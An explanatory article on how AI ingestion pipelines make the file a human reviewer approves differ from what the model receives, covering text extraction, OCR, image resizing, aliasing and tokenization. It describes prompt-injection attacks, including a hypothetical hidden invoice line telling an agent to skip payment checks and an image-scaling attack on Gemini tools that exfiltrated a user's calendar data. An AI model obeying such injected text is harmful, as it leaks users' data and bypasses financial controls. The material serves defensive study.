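# Divergence between what human reviewers see and what AI models ingest

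## How a file becomes model input

People usually look at a document before giving it to an AI model, and in many workplaces someone must approve it first. The data the model receives is different from the document they saw. A model is a neural network, which takes in only numbers. Text becomes a sequence of tokens, which are numbered units from a fixed vocabulary, and images and sound become arrays of numbers. To produce these numbers, software opens the file, draws its pages or extracts their text, shrinks images, adds instructions and sometimes cuts whatever does not fit.

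The *reviewed version* is what a person sees when they inspect an input in a given viewer or interface. The *model input* is the token sequence and the image or audio arrays that the model computes on. The *ingestion layer* is all the software that turns a submitted file or message into the model input. A *divergence* is a difference in content between the reviewed version and the model input made from the same source, and it means a person may approve content that differs from what the model processes.

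Suppose a supplier emails an invoice to a company whose accounts clerk uses an AI agent, a model with software tools for carrying out tasks, to enter bills and prepare payments. The email has two attachments. One is a two-page PDF. Its first page, produced by accounting software, lists the goods and the total, and its second page is a scan of a signed delivery note. The other attachment is a 3,840 × 2,160 pixel photograph of the delivered crates. The clerk reads the email, opens both attachments, finds nothing wrong and tells the agent to go ahead.

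### Opening the files

An email travels as one text file, with any attachments encoded inside it. Many emails carry their message twice, once as plain text and once as formatted HTML. The clerk's mail program shows the formatted copy, but the ingestion layer may take the plain-text one. Some products accept the whole email file. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* lists email files among the accepted formats and adds that what ChatGPT can do with a file depends on its contents, the chosen model and the available tools.

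What a model receives from a file depends largely on the file type. OpenAI's *File inputs* states that a PDF reaches a model with vision capabilities as both text and page images, but a Word or PowerPoint file yields only text, without its embedded pictures and charts. If the supplier had pasted the scanned delivery note into a Word document, the model would have received none of it. Similarly, according to Google's *Document understanding* guide for the Gemini API (the interface through which other programs send requests to Gemini models), every document type except PDF becomes plain text and loses its charts, diagrams and formatting.

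Opening the photograph means decoding the compressed JPEG into a grid of pixels. According to *Vision*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models, Claude receives only the first frame of an animation and none of an image's metadata. OpenAI's models also don't process metadata or original file names. A phone often stores the date and place of a photograph as metadata, and the clerk's viewer may display them. A model that gets only the pixels cannot use this metadata to check when the crates arrived.

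### Two routes through a PDF page

A PDF page is stored as a list of drawing commands. A viewer follows them to paint letter shapes at given positions, a process called *rendering*. *Text extraction* recovers a character string from the file's internal data without looking at the displayed page. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes extraction as a chain of lookups. For each character code on the page, the extractor looks in the font for a table that translates codes into Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. If the font has no such table, the extractor infers the character from the name of the letter shape, and if that fails, it uses the raw code as a Unicode number. Extractors handle doubtful cases differently, and the PDF standard does not require the extracted text to match the painted page.

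Extraction normally gets the words and figures on the invoice's first page right, but it is less reliable at preserving the layout. The file may store the column of descriptions before the column of prices, in which case an extractor that follows the stored order returns all the descriptions and then all the prices.

Services now usually send the model both an image of each page and the text extracted from it. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the Claude service does this for every page. The text typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page, and the image costs extra. OpenAI also sends both with its vision models, as does Google from Gemini 3 on. Google does not charge for the extracted text, so customers cannot tell from the bill how much text the model received with the images.

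In some cases, however, the model receives only a document's extracted text, and a user could easily miss this. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers Claude through an interface named Converse, which gives the model page images only if the customer has switched on citations, a feature with a different purpose. Otherwise, the model gets only the extracted text. Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens in that mode and about 7,000 with images. In Claude's own app, according to Anthropic, Claude can analyze both text and visual elements in documents of up to 100 pages, but processes only the text in documents of 101 to 1,000 pages. According to OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ*, ChatGPT Enterprise reads the pictures in a PDF attached to a prompt, but uses only the text when the same PDF is a project file or background knowledge for a custom version of ChatGPT.

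The page looks the same in the clerk's PDF viewer in all these cases. Liu and Ming observe that users do not usually see the extracted text beside the rendered document. They built 25 kinds of mismatch and tested them on seven commercial services, each of which let through at least 12.

### The scanned page

The second page of the PDF may contain no characters, only a picture of the delivery note. Optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies the characters in a picture and outputs them as text. Many scanners run OCR themselves and store the result as an invisible text layer. Text extraction then returns the scanner's OCR output, including any errors, such as an 8 that should be a 3. Without this layer, extraction returns nothing.

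The ingestion layer does not always extract text from a scanned PDF. Google's *Document understanding* page for Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, lists OCR for scanned PDFs as off by default for one group of models. With OCR off, the model receives the page as an image and has to read the letters itself. This avoids OCR errors but leaves no transcript for a reviewer to compare with the original. For text-heavy documents such as contracts, Google recommends PDFs with real text over scans.

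Companies that pass requests between customers and model developers add their own rules. OpenRouter, which serves many developers' models, uses a model's own PDF handling where it exists and otherwise runs the file through an OCR engine. When it uses OCR, it forwards all the text but at most eight extracted images per request. If the model doesn't accept images, OpenRouter removes them all, so the model would receive the typed text of the delivery note without the signature.

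### Resizing

Large images take a lot of computation to process, so most services shrink them by resampling, which means computing new pixels or audio samples from the old ones. Each pixel in the smaller image blends or replaces several old ones, so the image loses fine detail first.

Anthropic divides an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each patch as one visual token. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 visual tokens; for the other Claude models, both limits are 1,568. An image must meet both limits. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568, but the page would need 2,145 visual tokens, so the service reduces it to 924 by 1,307 for the older models. It then adds a blank strip at the bottom to bring the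 height to a multiple of 28.

OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and a setting called "detail". Google sets a token allowance for each kind of material. *Media resolution* lists a default of 1,120 tokens for an image on Gemini 3 and 4, with other settings ranging from 280 to 2,240. The figures below are for the clerk's photograph of the crates. Those for GPT-6 Astra are calculated with OpenAI's published formula.

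| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 × 1,449 pixels | 4,784 |
| Other Claude models | 1,456 × 819 pixels | 1,560 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default ("original") | unchanged | 9,792 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | at most 2,500 patches | at most 3,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 288 pixels | 173 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | not stated | about 1,120 |

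Token counts cannot be compared directly across developers, because a token covers a different amount of the image in each system, but pixel sizes can. An older Claude model receives about one pixel for every seven in the file. At OpenAI's lowest setting, a serial number stencilled on a crate may be too blurred to read, though the clerk can read it by zooming in.

How software fits a picture to size can matter as much as the final size. In *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, Santillana (2026) had Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, transcribe 50 images of security software. Its word recall, the share of on-screen words it recovered, was 0.93 at the chosen pixel budget but 0.52 when the software letterboxed the images, fitting each one into a fixed frame and filling the rest with blank bars. The size of the drop will not carry over to other systems, because the test covered one small model and one narrow set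 of pictures, but both runs used the same model and source images.

PDF pages go through this stage too, but users have less control over it. Anthropic turns the pages into images on its own servers, at dimensions the customer cannot set. Google scales large pages down to at most 3,072 by 3,072 pixels and small ones up to 768 by 768. One Google guide gives 258 tokens per page, while another gives a default of 560 for Gemini 3 and 4. The lower figure may be left over from earlier models.

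Users do not normally see the resized image. Anthropic lets developers mark an image so that the service rejects it instead of shrinking it, and the error message gives the largest size that would fit. This option does not cover PDF pages. Anthropic advises developers who compress images before sending them to inspect the compressed versions, because heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read.

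### From characters to tokens

The text from the email and the PDF may next pass through character normalization, which replaces different encodings of the same or similar characters with one standard form. For example, Unicode can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and normalization picks one. Some systems skip this step, and some apply a stronger variant that also turns special forms of characters into ordinary ones. If a price of 450 on the invoice carries a superscript 2 for a footnote, the stronger variant may turn it into 4502, while the clerk still sees a small raised numeral on the page.

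A *chat template* then joins the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the agent's tools, the clerk's request and the contents of the files into a single sequence. The template is a fixed pattern with special markers that show where each part begins and whom it comes from. Pictures go into the same sequence. In the model that Santillana built, the template holds a placeholder for the image, and software fills it with 729 lists of numbers, one for each patch. The network processes these lists just as it processes text tokens. This stage mostly adds material, and the clerk usually sees only the request and the file names in the chat window.

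The supplier's words and the clerk's words are now in one sequence, separated only by the markers and the model's training. This makes *prompt injection* possible, where a model treats text in outside material as an instruction. A line in the invoice telling the agent to skip the usual payment checks would be an attempt at this. If text extraction recovered the line but the viewer never displayed it, the clerk could not have seen it and objected.

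Tokenization turns the finished text into numbers by splitting it into pieces from the tokenizer's vocabulary, called tokens, and replacing each one with its number. Google's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. Unusually, users can inspect the result of this step in the Vertex AI console, where clicking the token count shows the token numbers and the text they stand for. More often, developers can get only a token count, from which they can tell that a document is longer than expected but not what the extra text consists of.

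### When the input is too long

Every model has a *context window*, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. Services either reject an oversized input or truncate it. A rejection is obvious to the user, but truncation is harder to notice. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image, which the service rejects because it needs 35,344 patches on GPT-5.6 at original detail and the limit is 30,000. In Google's Vertex AI console, tokens beyond the limit are cut from the prompt and the model answers from the rest.

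Two pages and a photograph will not fill a modern context window, though a year of correspondence with the same supplier might. Some content is cut well before the window is full. If the supplier attached a spreadsheet with 1,400 past orders on one sheet, OpenAI's file handling would pass on at most the first 1,000 rows, along with a model-written summary. The clerk could scroll through all 1,400 rows but would not see the summary, because it isn't in the file.

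### Who reviews, and what they look at

The clerk who approves an agent's task is one of many kinds of human reviewer. Liu and Ming list invoices, contracts, compliance submissions and manuscripts under review among the outside documents that organizations feed to models. A journal referee reads the manuscript as a rendered PDF, and a judge sees an exhibit on paper or on a screen. Content moderators see a post as the platform displays it, which may already be a resized copy of what the user uploaded. Data curators, who select material for training models, often sample text after extraction, so they can catch a garbled table but may never see the page it came from.

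Auditors work after the fact, so they depend on what the operator kept. A stored copy of the invoice lets an auditor repeat the clerk's inspection. To examine the model input, the auditor needs either a log of the token sequence and image arrays, or the original file and the exact version and settings of every program that processed it.

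## What counts as a divergence, and what does not

In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a study of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, Li (2026) treats the reviewed version and the model input as two functions of one file *f*. H_R(f) is what a person sees when the application R displays the file in its default view, and E(f) is the text the model receives. A divergence is a difference between the two.

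A displayed page and a string of characters are different kinds of object, so comparing them takes a common measure. Liu and Ming compare claims, such as "the total is 450". For a document D, they write V(D) for the set of claims a person can see and X_e(D) for the set of claims in the text that the extractor e produces. They then set two conditions:

- *Soundness*: X_e(D) contains no material claim that V(D) lacks or contradicts.
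- *Completeness*: X_e(D) leaves out no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

Both studies deal with extracted text. When a service also sends page images, the model may receive two versions of the same number, such as a price of 450 in the image and 4502 in the text. The input is then complete because it contains the right price, but unsound because it also contains a wrong one.

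The operator's standing instructions and the tool descriptions are part of the model input but do not come from the file, so they are not divergences. A model-written summary that a service attaches to a long spreadsheet is derived from the file, and an error in it makes the input unsound.

### Four kinds of difference

An ingestion layer can add content, omit it, substitute one thing for another or change the order. Li built test files for all four.

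| Kind | Reviewed version | Model input | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | A compliance report that mentions no security certification | The same report with a claim of certification | Soundness |
| Omission | A manual with a pressure limit of 80 psi in the footer | The manual without the limit | Completeness |
| Substitution | A budget total of $1,000 | A budget total of 1,000,000 | Both |
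| Reordering | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | Both |

The certification claim is in text that Word hides by default. The footer lies outside the main body of a Word file, and some extractors read only the body. The budget spreadsheet stores 1,000,000, which a common number format makes Excel display in thousands, but most extractors return the stored number. On the slide, the three words are in separate text boxes. The file format defines no reading order for them, so the order depends on the extractor.

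Reordering is easy to overlook because it keeps every word, so a check that ignores word order won't detect it. It is often harmless, as when a list of delivered goods comes out in a different order, but it matters where position carries meaning, as in a table or a contract clause. Liu and Ming give the example of a two-column page that a person reads across as A B C D E F and an extractor returns as A C E B D F. On the supplier's invoice, that order would separate the descriptions from their prices.

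Whether a difference is an addition or a replacement can also depend on whether we compare characters or claims. In another of Li's files, Word hides the letters "un" in front of "authorized". The hidden letters are an addition to the characters, but they replace a finding with its opposite. Soundness and completeness concern claims, so this file violates both.

These differences don't require a hostile author. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) tests agents that work from a text version of what is on a screen. They complete at least 82.6% of the tasks when they receive the true text, but every group of agents loses at least 29.5 percentage points when a separate reader model produces the text from a screenshot. The researchers varied content and order separately for one agent. Its completion rate fell by 21.8 points with correct text in the reader model's order, and by 47.0 with misread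 text in the correct order. When the order was already wrong, misreading lowered the rate by a further 30.4 points, so the two losses partly overlap. The reader model is part of the acting agent's ingestion layer, and the reader model's mistakes are ordinary substitutions and reorderings.

### Which differences matter

Nearly every step of ingestion loses something, so if every loss counted as a divergence, almost every file would have one. Li examined 2,229 ordinary Office files from public collections and found speaker notes, which a slide show does not display but many extractors return, in 71% of the presentations. Footers appeared in 56% of the Word documents, and a displayed value differed materially from the stored one in 7% of the spreadsheets. A detector that flagged all of these features would flag the majority of harmless files.

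Both studies therefore judge a difference by its effect on a task. Liu and Ming call a claim material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the facts expected in a summary or the answer to a question. Li asks whether the difference changes the answer, such as an approval or a reported value, and not just the wording of a summary. The same difference can matter for one task but not another. A shrunken photograph of the supplier's crates may be good enough for counting them but not for reading a serial number.

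These tests check only the model's output, which is not enough when a person has to approve the input. Suppose the invoice has a hidden line telling the agent to skip the payment checks, and the agent ignores it. The payment is correct, but the clerk would have refused to go ahead if they had seen that line. A *material difference* is therefore one that would change either the reviewer's decision or the outcome of the model's task.

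This standard is hard to apply when the reviewer does not know the task in advance. For example, a company may add approved documents to a searchable collection that a model later uses to answer other people's questions. A missing footer that did not affect the first summary could then change an answer a year later. The company must either make its approval check stricter than any single task requires or accept that some material differences will get through.

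Li also tested whether a divergence alone can change a model's answer. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 each received text that a common extractor had produced from four of the test files, and text from clean versions with the same visible content. Each model answered a neutral question about each file ten times. Every answer followed the text the model had received, so the answers were always wrong for the test files and right for the clean versions. Claude checked the inflated total against the line items, but these were inflated too, so it concluded that the total was correct. Li designed these files to diverge, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary files lead to wrong answers.

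### The reviewer's viewer

H_R(f) includes the R because two applications can display the same file differently. Li describes a Word paragraph that reads "the contract is valid", with the word "not" in a floating text box. One program may place the box between "is" and "valid", and another may place it elsewhere. Li also opened files in two separately developed viewers, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look. One misread the budget spreadsheet's number format, so two careful reviewers could report different totals from the same file.

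A statement that the model received what the reviewer saw is therefore incomplete unless it names the viewing software. Liu and Ming avoided the problem in their experiments by keeping a test document only if the altered claim was invisible in all ten PDF programs they used. A company does not need such a strict rule if it knows which software its reviewers use.

### When the model misperceives the same pixels

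The ingestion layer ends where the model's own computation begins. In a model that handles images, the first stage of that computation is usually a vision encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into internal features. Errors from that point on are model errors, even if they look the same to the user as ingestion errors.

An *adversarial example* is an input with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that cause a model to misclassify it. If the reviewer inspects the altered image and the model receives the same pixels, there is no divergence, even though the person and the model interpret the image differently.

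*When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines another failure of perception. The researchers collected 1,076 images from a working content-moderation system, with web addresses, contact details or slogans worked into their broad shapes and shading. People can read this *squint text* by squinting or stepping back. The researchers scored transcripts from 0 to 100 by how closely the characters matched the correct text. Six people scored 98.6. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 8.3 and 24.4, and often reported that the image had no text.

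Two results suggest that the text had reached the model. The researchers trained simple classifiers on features from the vision encoder of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. On synthetic images, the classifiers detected hidden text almost perfectly but were much worse at identifying the characters. Further training then raised the model's score on the moderation images from 26.5 to 88.6, with only the original image as input. Training cannot restore content that the ingestion layer removed, so most of the text must have been in the model input. Blurring the images also helped, even with the number of visual tokens unchanged, which suggests that fine texture masks the letters. The researchers could not look inside the commercial models, so the explanation is likely but unproven for those models.

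The study also included shrunken copies of the images, one at an eighth of the original width and height and one at 40 by 40 pixels. According to an appendix, the model's preprocessor requires at least 65,536 pixels, so it enlarged both copies to about 256 by 256 before they reached the encoder. The reported sizes therefore describe the images before enlargement. The two conditions still differed, because the 40 by 40 copies had lost more fine detail. Experimenters who test perception need to record the model input as well as the files they submit.

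### Evidence that arrives but goes unused

A model can also receive evidence it is able to read and still answer as if the evidence were not there. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, measured this with 300 questions from three question-answering datasets. For each question, Shi rendered only the passages needed for the answer as an image. The models answered from the original text, from the image, and from their own transcript of the image. Shi counted the evidence as recognized if the correct answer appeared word for word in a separate transcript by the same model, so missing text cannot explain a wrong answer to such a question.

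Qwen3-VL-8B recognized the evidence for 84% of the questions when the letters were 15 pixels high. On those questions, it was 70.8% accurate when given the original text, 66.4% when given its own transcript and 55.7% when given the image. Shi calls the 10.7-point difference between transcript and image the *read–use gap*. Most wrong answers were other names or facts from the same passage, so the model had usually picked the wrong item rather than misread the right one. Larger models in the same family recognized more text but had about the same gap. On a subset of 90 questions, GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points and Gemini 4 had none.

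Researchers disagree about why models do worse when text arrives as an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, analysed more than 5,000 errors and concluded that image input suppresses reasoning. With image input, most of their models shortened their answers by a factor of 8.6 to 85 and skipped the working. Shi's results suggest instead that the model mainly needs the evidence in words. In two models that reason before answering, a transcript written without sight of the question recovered about two thirds of the benefit of reasoning. When Shi deleted the answer from the written reasoning, the benefit disappeared. The two explanations may fit different tasks. Sun and colleagues found their largest gaps in arithmetic problems, which need several steps, whereas Shi's questions require finding a fact in a passage.

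*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 30 models the same 1,500 questions as text and as images of text. Accuracy was lower on the images by 1.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 11.7 points for GPT-5.2. The paper attributes the drop mainly to perception, but its comparison does not separate misreading the text from failing to use it, so it cannot settle the dispute.

Even when the ingestion layer removes no content, it can cause a model not to use evidence. On pages from real documents, Qwen3-VL-8B had no read–use gap at 144 dots per inch, but at 48 it had a gap of 25.8 points on questions about text. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a borderline case in models that cut an image into tiles, where the number of tiles depends on the image's size. In one example, a one-pixel difference in height changed the number of tiles from four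 to two and flipped the model's answer between the correct "24" and an incorrect "1". The researchers then collected 300 errors that they could correct by changing only this processing, not the image. In 59.3% of them, the model could still transcribe the needed text when told what to read, so the evidence had reached the model. The remaining errors could be due to lost detail or poor perception.

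It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether evidence was lost before it reached the model or arrived and went unused, because both produce the same behaviour. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and constructs pairs of different images that become identical after resizing. Only identical inputs prove that the evidence is gone. Measuring how similar two inputs are is not enough, because some model could exploit even the smallest difference between them. If a model can transcribe a text, the text arrived, but a failed transcription may mean either that the text was missing or that the model failed to read it.

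### Instructions and data in plain sight

Prompt injection does not require a divergence. If the line about the payment checks is in ordinary type, the clerk can see it, though they may not realize what it could do, and the model receives the same line. The versions agree, so comparing them would not catch this attack. Conversely, Li's test files contain no instructions, so a detector that looks for instructions finds nothing in them.

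In other cases a person can see all of the data but cannot foresee its effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, which never mention cats. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" A data curator who read every number would have seen exactly what the student received, so the reviewed version and the model input match, even though the curator could not have foreseen the result.

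### Hard cases

Office files can contain picture descriptions that screen-reading software speaks aloud to blind readers. Li counts these descriptions as invisible because the default view omits them. By that measure, many well-made accessible documents diverge. Liu and Ming argue that the extracted text need not always match the displayed page, but that the operator must decide which differences are legitimate and block the others. The description "signed delivery note" beside a picture of one adds no new claim, so the input remains sound. Li put a false claim of vendor approval in the description of a drawing, which makes the input unsound. PDF files can also carry replacement text for accessibility, and Liu and Ming show a page that displays "SAFE" while some extractors return "FRAUD". A blind reviewer reviews the description instead of the picture, so a model that receives the picture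 may get details that the reviewer never had.

Hidden content that the reviewer could have found but did not look for can still count as a divergence, depending on the view the reviewer used. Li assumes a reviewer who neither reveals hidden text nor inspects the file's markup, because ordinary users do neither. Speaker notes that reach the model are a divergence for someone who watched the slide show, but not for someone who worked in a view that displays them. If a reviewer skips page 40 of a contract and the model received the same page, the review is incomplete but there is no divergence, because the viewer offers that page like any other.

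A faithful translation may share no words with the original. Suppose the supplier writes in Polish and the service translates the invoice into English before the model receives it. If the English contains the same claims, the input is sound and complete for paying the bill. The translation becomes a material difference if the task depends on the exact wording, such as quoting a clause or choosing between two readings of an ambiguous term.

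The last case is a detail too small for anyone to read, such as a tiny serial number in the photograph of the crates. If neither the clerk nor the model can make it out, there is no divergence. There is one if the clerk can read the number by zooming in but the resized copy has lost it. There can also be one if the detail is stored as text. Li tested half-point type, which is far too small to read on a page, and found that a program using the document's text layer still picked it up. People also differ in what they can make out. Peng and colleagues report that two readers, who were allowed to squint, recovered the hidden text in an average of 35.7% of the 56 images in another collection. A firm rule for small details has to specify a zoom level as well as a viewer.

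## Image resizing, compression and files that hold two pictures

Resizing the photograph of the crates may erase a serial number, depending on how small the new copy is and how the software computes each new pixel, which varies between programs.

### How software computes a smaller image

Most resizing methods compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, divides this into four steps. The software finds where the new pixel falls on the old grid, collects the old pixels around that point, weights each one by its distance from the point, and adds up the weighted values. The rule that assigns the weights is called the *filter*, and its width is the number of old pixels it spans along a row.

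Suppose software reduces a row of 16 pixels to four. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the row crosses a white label with two thin black strokes and a black border:

255 255 255 255 | 0 255 255 255 | 255 255 0 255 | 0 0 0 0

Each new pixel has to represent four original pixels, and the bars separate these groups of four. The centre of each group lies halfway between its second and third pixels.

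| Filter | Source pixels that affect the result | New row |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, copying the first pixel of each group | 4 of 16 | 255, 0, 255, 0 |
| Nearest neighbour, copying the third pixel of each group | 4 of 16 | 255, 255, 0, 0 |
| Bilinear, two pixels wide | 8 of 16 | 255, 255, 128, 0 |
| Bilinear, eight pixels wide | 16 of 16 | 228, 215, 167, 27 |
| Averaging, four pixels wide | 16 of 16 | 255, 191, 191, 0 |

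Nearest neighbour copies one old pixel for each new one and ignores the rest, so 12 of the 16 pixels could have any value without changing the new row. It also erases one of the two equally thin strokes and widens the other to fill a whole new pixel. Averaging weights every pixel in the group equally, so both strokes become the same light grey. A bilinear filter gives the most weight to the pixels nearest the centre, and the result depends heavily on the filter's width.

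In a whole image, the software skips pixels both horizontally and vertically. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper limit of (σ/β)² for the share of source pixels that affect the result, where β is the factor by which the image shrinks in each direction and σ is the width of the filter in pixels. The clerk's photograph shrinks by a factor of 7.5, from 3,840 to 512 pixels across, so nearest neighbour would use at most 1.8% of its pixels and a bilinear filter two pixels wide would use at most 7.1%. The clerk could see detail in all the other pixels when looking at the full-size photograph.

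### Aliasing

According to the sampling theorem, regular samples can reconstruct a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. In an image, frequency means how often light and dark alternate over a given distance. A 4-to-1 reduction leaves one sample for every four original pixels, so the smaller image can represent only patterns that repeat no more often than once every eight original pixels.

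Resizing can add content to an image as well as remove it. Detail too fine for the new pixel grid can appear as a coarser pattern that the original does not contain, an effect called *aliasing*. For example, if stripes repeat every five pixels and resizing keeps only every fourth pixel, the result shows broader stripes that repeat every 20 original pixels.

The usual remedy for aliasing is to blur the image before sampling, so that detail too fine to keep becomes an even grey. The blurring filter has to widen in proportion to the reduction. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that many common programs do not widen it. When they shrank a picture of a circle by a factor of eight, Pillow, a widely used image library, widened its filter to match. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch, at their default settings, kept the filter narrow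 and produced severe aliasing, even when the filter had the same name as Pillow's.

The two bilinear rows in the table show the same difference. Quiring and colleagues inspected the libraries' source code and found that the bilinear filter was always two pixels wide in OpenCV and TensorFlow, but that its width in Pillow was twice the reduction factor. The versions they inspected are now old, but *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) shows that the libraries still differ in antialiasing, rounding and cropping, which can lead to different pixels.

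Rounding alone can make two programs produce opposite images from the same file. In the 4-to-1 example, the centre of each group is equally close to two pixels, so a nearest-neighbour program needs a rule for choosing one. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) describes a test image that nearest neighbour turned entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV. The difference is usually much less obvious in real photographs, but it can still make a model less reliable. An auditor therefore needs more than a record that a service "resized the image with a bilinear filter" to reproduce the model input.

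Images are often resized several times. The supplier's phone may shrink the photograph for email, and the AI service may shrink it again. Shocher shows that halving an image's size twice does not generally give the same result as reducing it to a quarter in one step. Averaging is an exception when the factors are whole numbers and the grids line up. In one test, Shocher reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels, either directly or in two to five steps. With the standard libraries, the resulting pixels depended on the route, and so did an image classifier's top answer for some of the crops. The test measured only consistency, not which route gave better answers.

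Even moderate blurring can ruin long codes. In the work on security screenshots described above, Santillana estimated that one vision encoder preserved about 61% of the individual characters in its input. An eight-character memory address is correct only if all eight characters are, so the expected success rate is 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 1.9%. Santillana observed no correct addresses. Another encoder raised the figure to 81%, so resizing was not the only cause. The same arithmetic applies to the account number needed to pay an invoice, which may be lost on a resized page even when most words are legible.

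### From image classifiers to AI assistants

Xiao, Chen and colleagues showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) that someone could exploit resizing. Image classifiers at the time required a fixed input size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software resized almost every picture. The researchers made an image that looked like a sheep to a person but became a wolf when the software shrank it. Baidu's image service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with a confidence of 0.94. The method also worked on services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. It did not rely on a weakness in any particular model, because the picture changed before the model received it.

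Quiring and colleagues traced the problem to scaling filters that ignore most of an image's pixels. They also asked 36 people to look at manipulated pictures. The participants missed most of the manipulations when the target software was OpenCV or TensorFlow and the image was shrunk by a factor of more than five. They always noticed the second picture when the target was Pillow's bilinear or bicubic filter, because an attacker can't hide a large change from viewers if the filter uses every pixel. Whether careful inspection helped therefore depended on software that the participants could not see. Later work, including *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), developed automatic detectors.

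Modern vision-language models, which take both images and text, accept many image sizes, but the software around them often still shrinks large pictures. In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that this can expose deployed assistants to prompt injection. The firm used images containing instructions to the model that became visible only after shrinking. The attack worked on Gemini's web interface, command-line tool and API, as well as on Google Assistant on an Android phone, the Genspark agent service and Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers.

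Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the reduced one, so a developer checking the screen could not see the model's actual input. The command-line tool displayed no preview. Using that tool, the researchers got the assistant to send a user's calendar data to an outside email address. The attack also relied on a second weakness, a configuration that approved every tool call automatically. Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload dimensions instead of shrinking images, or showing users the version that the model receives.

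### Differences that disappear exactly

In the Trail of Bits demonstrations, the model received text that the person could not see. Cakiroglu and colleagues study the opposite case, where resizing completely removes a detail that a person can see.

The simplest example uses a filter that averages pixels in pairs. If one pixel in a pair becomes brighter by 20 and the other darker by 20, their average stays the same. A person may be able to see the resulting stripe in the full-size image, but the smaller image is identical with or without it.

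Bicubic filters use more pixels and less obvious weights, but they have similar blind spots. For a 2-to-1 reduction, Pillow's bicubic filter combines eight pixels in a row. Their weights, in 256ths, are −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3. Now suppose that four neighbouring pixels change in the proportions (1, −3, 3, −1). The filter moves two pixels at a time, so it can overlap this pattern in only five positions, and in each of them the weighted changes add up to zero. Two of the five sums are:

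29 × 1 + 111 × (−3) + 111 × 3 + 29 × (−1) = 0

(−3) × 1 + (−9) × (−3) + 29 × 3 + 111 × (−1) = 0

Multiplying all four changes by the same factor keeps the sums at zero, so the difference can be strong enough for a person to notice.

Shrinking an image turns many numbers into fewer, so some changes to the original must leave the result the same. Those changes generally involve fractions, but pixels hold only whole numbers. When the researchers rounded 72 such fractional patterns, about 1% of the output values still differed each time. Whole-number changes can leave the result exactly the same because resizing libraries also store their filter weights as whole numbers. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that for every such filter, some whole-number pattern has no effect on the result if the image is wide enough.

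However, the numbers in the pattern may be too large for an image, because a pixel value can change by at most 255. The largest number in the smallest pattern is 3 for a 2-to-1 bicubic reduction, but at least 28 billion for a 1.5-to-1 reduction, so no image can contain the second pattern.

#### Why more reasoning cannot help

The researchers call two images a *certified pair* if the software turns them into identical model inputs but the same question has opposite correct answers for them. In one example, the model must judge whether the statement "there are three marks" is correct for an image with three marks and for another with two.

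The theorem assumes that nothing after the resizing step has any other access to the original image, and that the question and the model's settings are the same for both images. The model then accepts the statement with the same probability *p* for both images. It is right with probability *p* for the first image and 1 − *p* for the second, so its average accuracy is exactly one half.

This holds for every model. Asking a model to look again, giving it more time to reason or taking a majority vote over many answers cannot improve its average accuracy, because each of these uses the same data. Only new information from the image can help, such as a crop at higher resolution. The theorem also limits accuracy on tests where only some pairs are certified. If 20% are certified, no model can average more than 90%.

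The first assumption may not hold for a system that sends the model a second, more detailed view, because the theorem applies only if the resized images match in that view too.

#### Tests and limits

The researchers built 45 pairs of images for three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisualPRM-8B. In every pair, the digests, or cryptographic fingerprints, of everything the image software passed on were identical for both images. The researchers could measure the model's decision scores for 18 pairs, and the two images in each of those pairs received exactly the same score.

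None of the 147 controls matched. Of these, 45 added a pattern that the filter does not cancel, 30 skipped the reduction, and 72 used the rounded patterns. On the controls without reduction, the model's accuracy was between 49.75% and 50.28%, about the same as guessing, even though its inputs and scores differed.

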